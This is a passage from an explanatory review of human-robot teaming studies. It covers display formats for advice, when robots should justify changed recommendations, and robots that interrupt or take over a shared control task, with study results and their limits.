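The drone's sensor missed 1% of mines and raised a false alarm at 10% of empty squares. If every square is equally likely to hold a mine at the start, each has a 4/45 chance, or about 9%. With the same kind of belief update that the scout robot used, one alarm raises that chance to 49%, and a second scan that detects nothing lowers it to about 1%. An arrow pointing to that square could then reverse, and a participant who saw only arrows would not know why. The heat map would show the drop as a change in the square's colour.

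| | Arrows | Heat map | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish (seconds) | 253 | 297 | 237 |
| Average time per move (seconds) | 8.6 | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Trust ranking (3 is best) | 1.32 | 2.16 | 2.52 |
| Moves that followed the recommendation | 83% | – | 78% |

People finished significantly faster with the combined display than with the heat map alone. But the combined display always came last, because participants had to learn its two parts first, so practice could explain some or all of this gain. Comparing the arrows with the heat map is fairer, since the researchers balanced their order. People took significantly less time per move with the arrows than with the heat map, though their total time was not significantly shorter. They trusted the heat map significantly more.

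Tabrez and colleagues suggest that the heat map helped people judge when to depart from the recommended path. With arrows alone, people who followed the advice more often needed fewer moves (a correlation of −0.49). With the combined display, the correlation was only −0.11, which could mean that people's departures were better informed. But with so few participants, the difference between these correlations could easily be due to chance. People also did not follow the advice significantly less often with the combined display.

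### When to justify a recommendation

Participants in the minefield disliked sudden changes of path and wanted to know the reason for them. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, developed a rule for choosing these moments. The robot assumes that the person still expects to follow its previous recommendation. It then measures two differences between the old and new recommendations: D, the difference in expected reward, and T, the difference in path. T adds up every square that is on one path but not the other, and gives nearby squares more weight:

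T = Σ γᵈ

Here *d* is a square's distance from the person, and γ is a number below 1. The value of a justification is the largest of three quantities: a multiple of D, a multiple of T, and a weighted sum of both. The robot speaks if this value exceeds the penalty for interrupting.

Suppose that both paths have the same reward, γ is 0.8, the multiple of T is 1 and the penalty for an interruption is 1. If the paths differ in two squares at distances 1 and 2, T is 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, so the robot justifies the change. If the two squares are at distances 8 and 9, T is only 0.30, so the robot changes the path without comment.

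Ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction watched recordings of a treasure hunt and rated how useful a justification would be at particular moments. On a scale from 1 to 5, the moments chosen by the rule averaged 4.16, compared with 2.74 for every fourth turn and 2.34 for every turn. The rule and the four-turn schedule each produced five justifications in 21 turns, so the rule's higher rating reflects better timing and not just fewer interruptions. Because the students only watched, this test does not show that the timing improves decisions.

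#### Promised results or the evidence behind them

Luebbers and colleagues then used the rule in a game with 91 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Players had 60 turns to dig up treasure in a maze while drones recommended where to dig. When the rule called for a justification, it took one of four forms, and a fifth group never received any:

- Long-term results: how many treasures the new path would yield on average, compared with the old one.
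- Short-term results: how many moves each path would take to reach a treasure.
- Full evidence: a heat map of the whole maze, with the chances of treasure at the old and new destinations.
- Local evidence: only the chances at these two destinations.

The paper calls the first two policy-centric and the last two environment-centric. The averages for the combined groups were:

| | No justification | Results | Evidence |
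|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 70.5% | 83.1% | 73.0% |
| Treasures found | 6.3 | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| Time per move (seconds) | 1.90 | 1.35 | 2.06 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.87 | 4.05 | 5.03 |
| Ease of interpreting the justification (1 to 7) | – | 4.28 | 5.20 |

People who saw the promised results as justification complied significantly more and found significantly more treasure than people who saw the evidence or no justification. But they trusted the drones significantly less than people who saw the evidence, and found the justifications harder to interpret. Neither kind of justification changed trust significantly compared with none.

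The performance gain came largely from players following the drones' advice. That advice was good, and players who followed it more often found more treasure (a correlation of 0.77). A promise of more treasure gives the player little to check, so it might be just as persuasive when the recommendation is bad. Luebbers and colleagues therefore recommend showing results when the robot is more competent than the person and evidence when it is less competent. The first recommendation fits their data, but the second is untested because nobody in the study worked with an incompetent robot.

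It is also unclear whether the justifications persuaded people at the moments they appeared. On those turns, compliance was 55.5% with promised results and 48.5% without a justification, but the difference was not significant. Most of the overall gain must have come from other turns, perhaps because the messages made people more willing to follow the drones in general.

### Interrupting or overriding a person

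A robot that shares the controls can do more than advise. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, had people steer a simulated robot across a frozen lake with holes and slippery squares. The person and the robot each knew about some of the slippery squares and were wrong about others. The robot could block a move or replace it with one of its own. The team's score was:

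80 − steps − 10 × falls − 2 × sensor checks + 30 for reaching the goal

A sensor check showed the person for certain which adjacent squares were slippery. Someone who reached the goal in 20 steps with one fall and three checks would score 80 − 20 − 10 − 6 + 30 = 74.

#### The effect of explaining

In the first experiment, the robot followed a fixed rule. It intervened when it expected a move to lead to a fall or an unnecessarily long route, and gave way if the person insisted. The researchers analysed data from 29 people, who each played two rounds with five versions of the robot: one that never intervened, one that interrupted, one that took control, and versions of the last two that also explained themselves.

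Scores were significantly higher with all four intervening robots than with the passive one, and highest when the robot took control. Explanations made no significant difference to scores with either kind of intervention, but they did affect preferences. Most people's favorite robot was the one that interrupted and explained, and their least favorite was the one that took control without explaining.

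Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the task was too simple for explanations to improve decisions. The intervention itself may also have conveyed most of the information. When the robot blocks a move, the person can guess that the next square is dangerous or the route is too long, since those are the only reasons it intervenes. If the robot takes control, the person doesn't need to understand the danger to avoid it.

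Explanations may matter more when a person has to judge the advice alone. In *Design of Human-Aware Robotic Decision Support Systems*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues report preliminary results from 36 people who played Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with suggestions from an imperfect robot. Explanations that identified the most important features reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among stronger players, but only under-reliance among weaker ones. Because the experiment compared three kinds of explanation and then divided people by skill, each result is based on very few players.

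#### The effect of adapting

Natarajan and colleagues also developed a robot that adapts to each person. It estimates how likely the person is to accept an intervention and updates this estimate after every response. The estimate starts at 50%. If the person accepts three of the first four interventions, for example, it rises to (1 + 3) ÷ (2 + 4), or 67%. Before each action, the robot simulates 100 possible continuations of the game to decide whether and how to intervene and whether to explain.

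The researchers analysed data from 25 new participants, who played with this adaptive robot, a fixed-rule version and an adversarial version designed to lower the score. Scores were significantly higher with the adaptive robot than with either of the others, and 68% of participants preferred it. Compared with the fixed-rule version, participants reported significantly more trust in the adaptive robot and more willingness to comply with it, but they did not like it significantly more.

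Explanations cannot account for this advantage, because the robot with the fixed rule also explained all its interventions. The study did not include an adaptive robot that never explained, so it cannot show whether choosing when to explain helped. Some of the gain may come from planning further ahead rather than from adapting to people, since the fixed rule considered only the next move and the adaptive robot looked much further ahead.

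Simulations give some evidence that adapting helps. On maps of the same size, the adaptive software averaged 79.8 points with simulated people. A version that planned with the same number of simulated continuations, but did not model the person's responses, averaged 18.3. The researchers did not test that version with real people.
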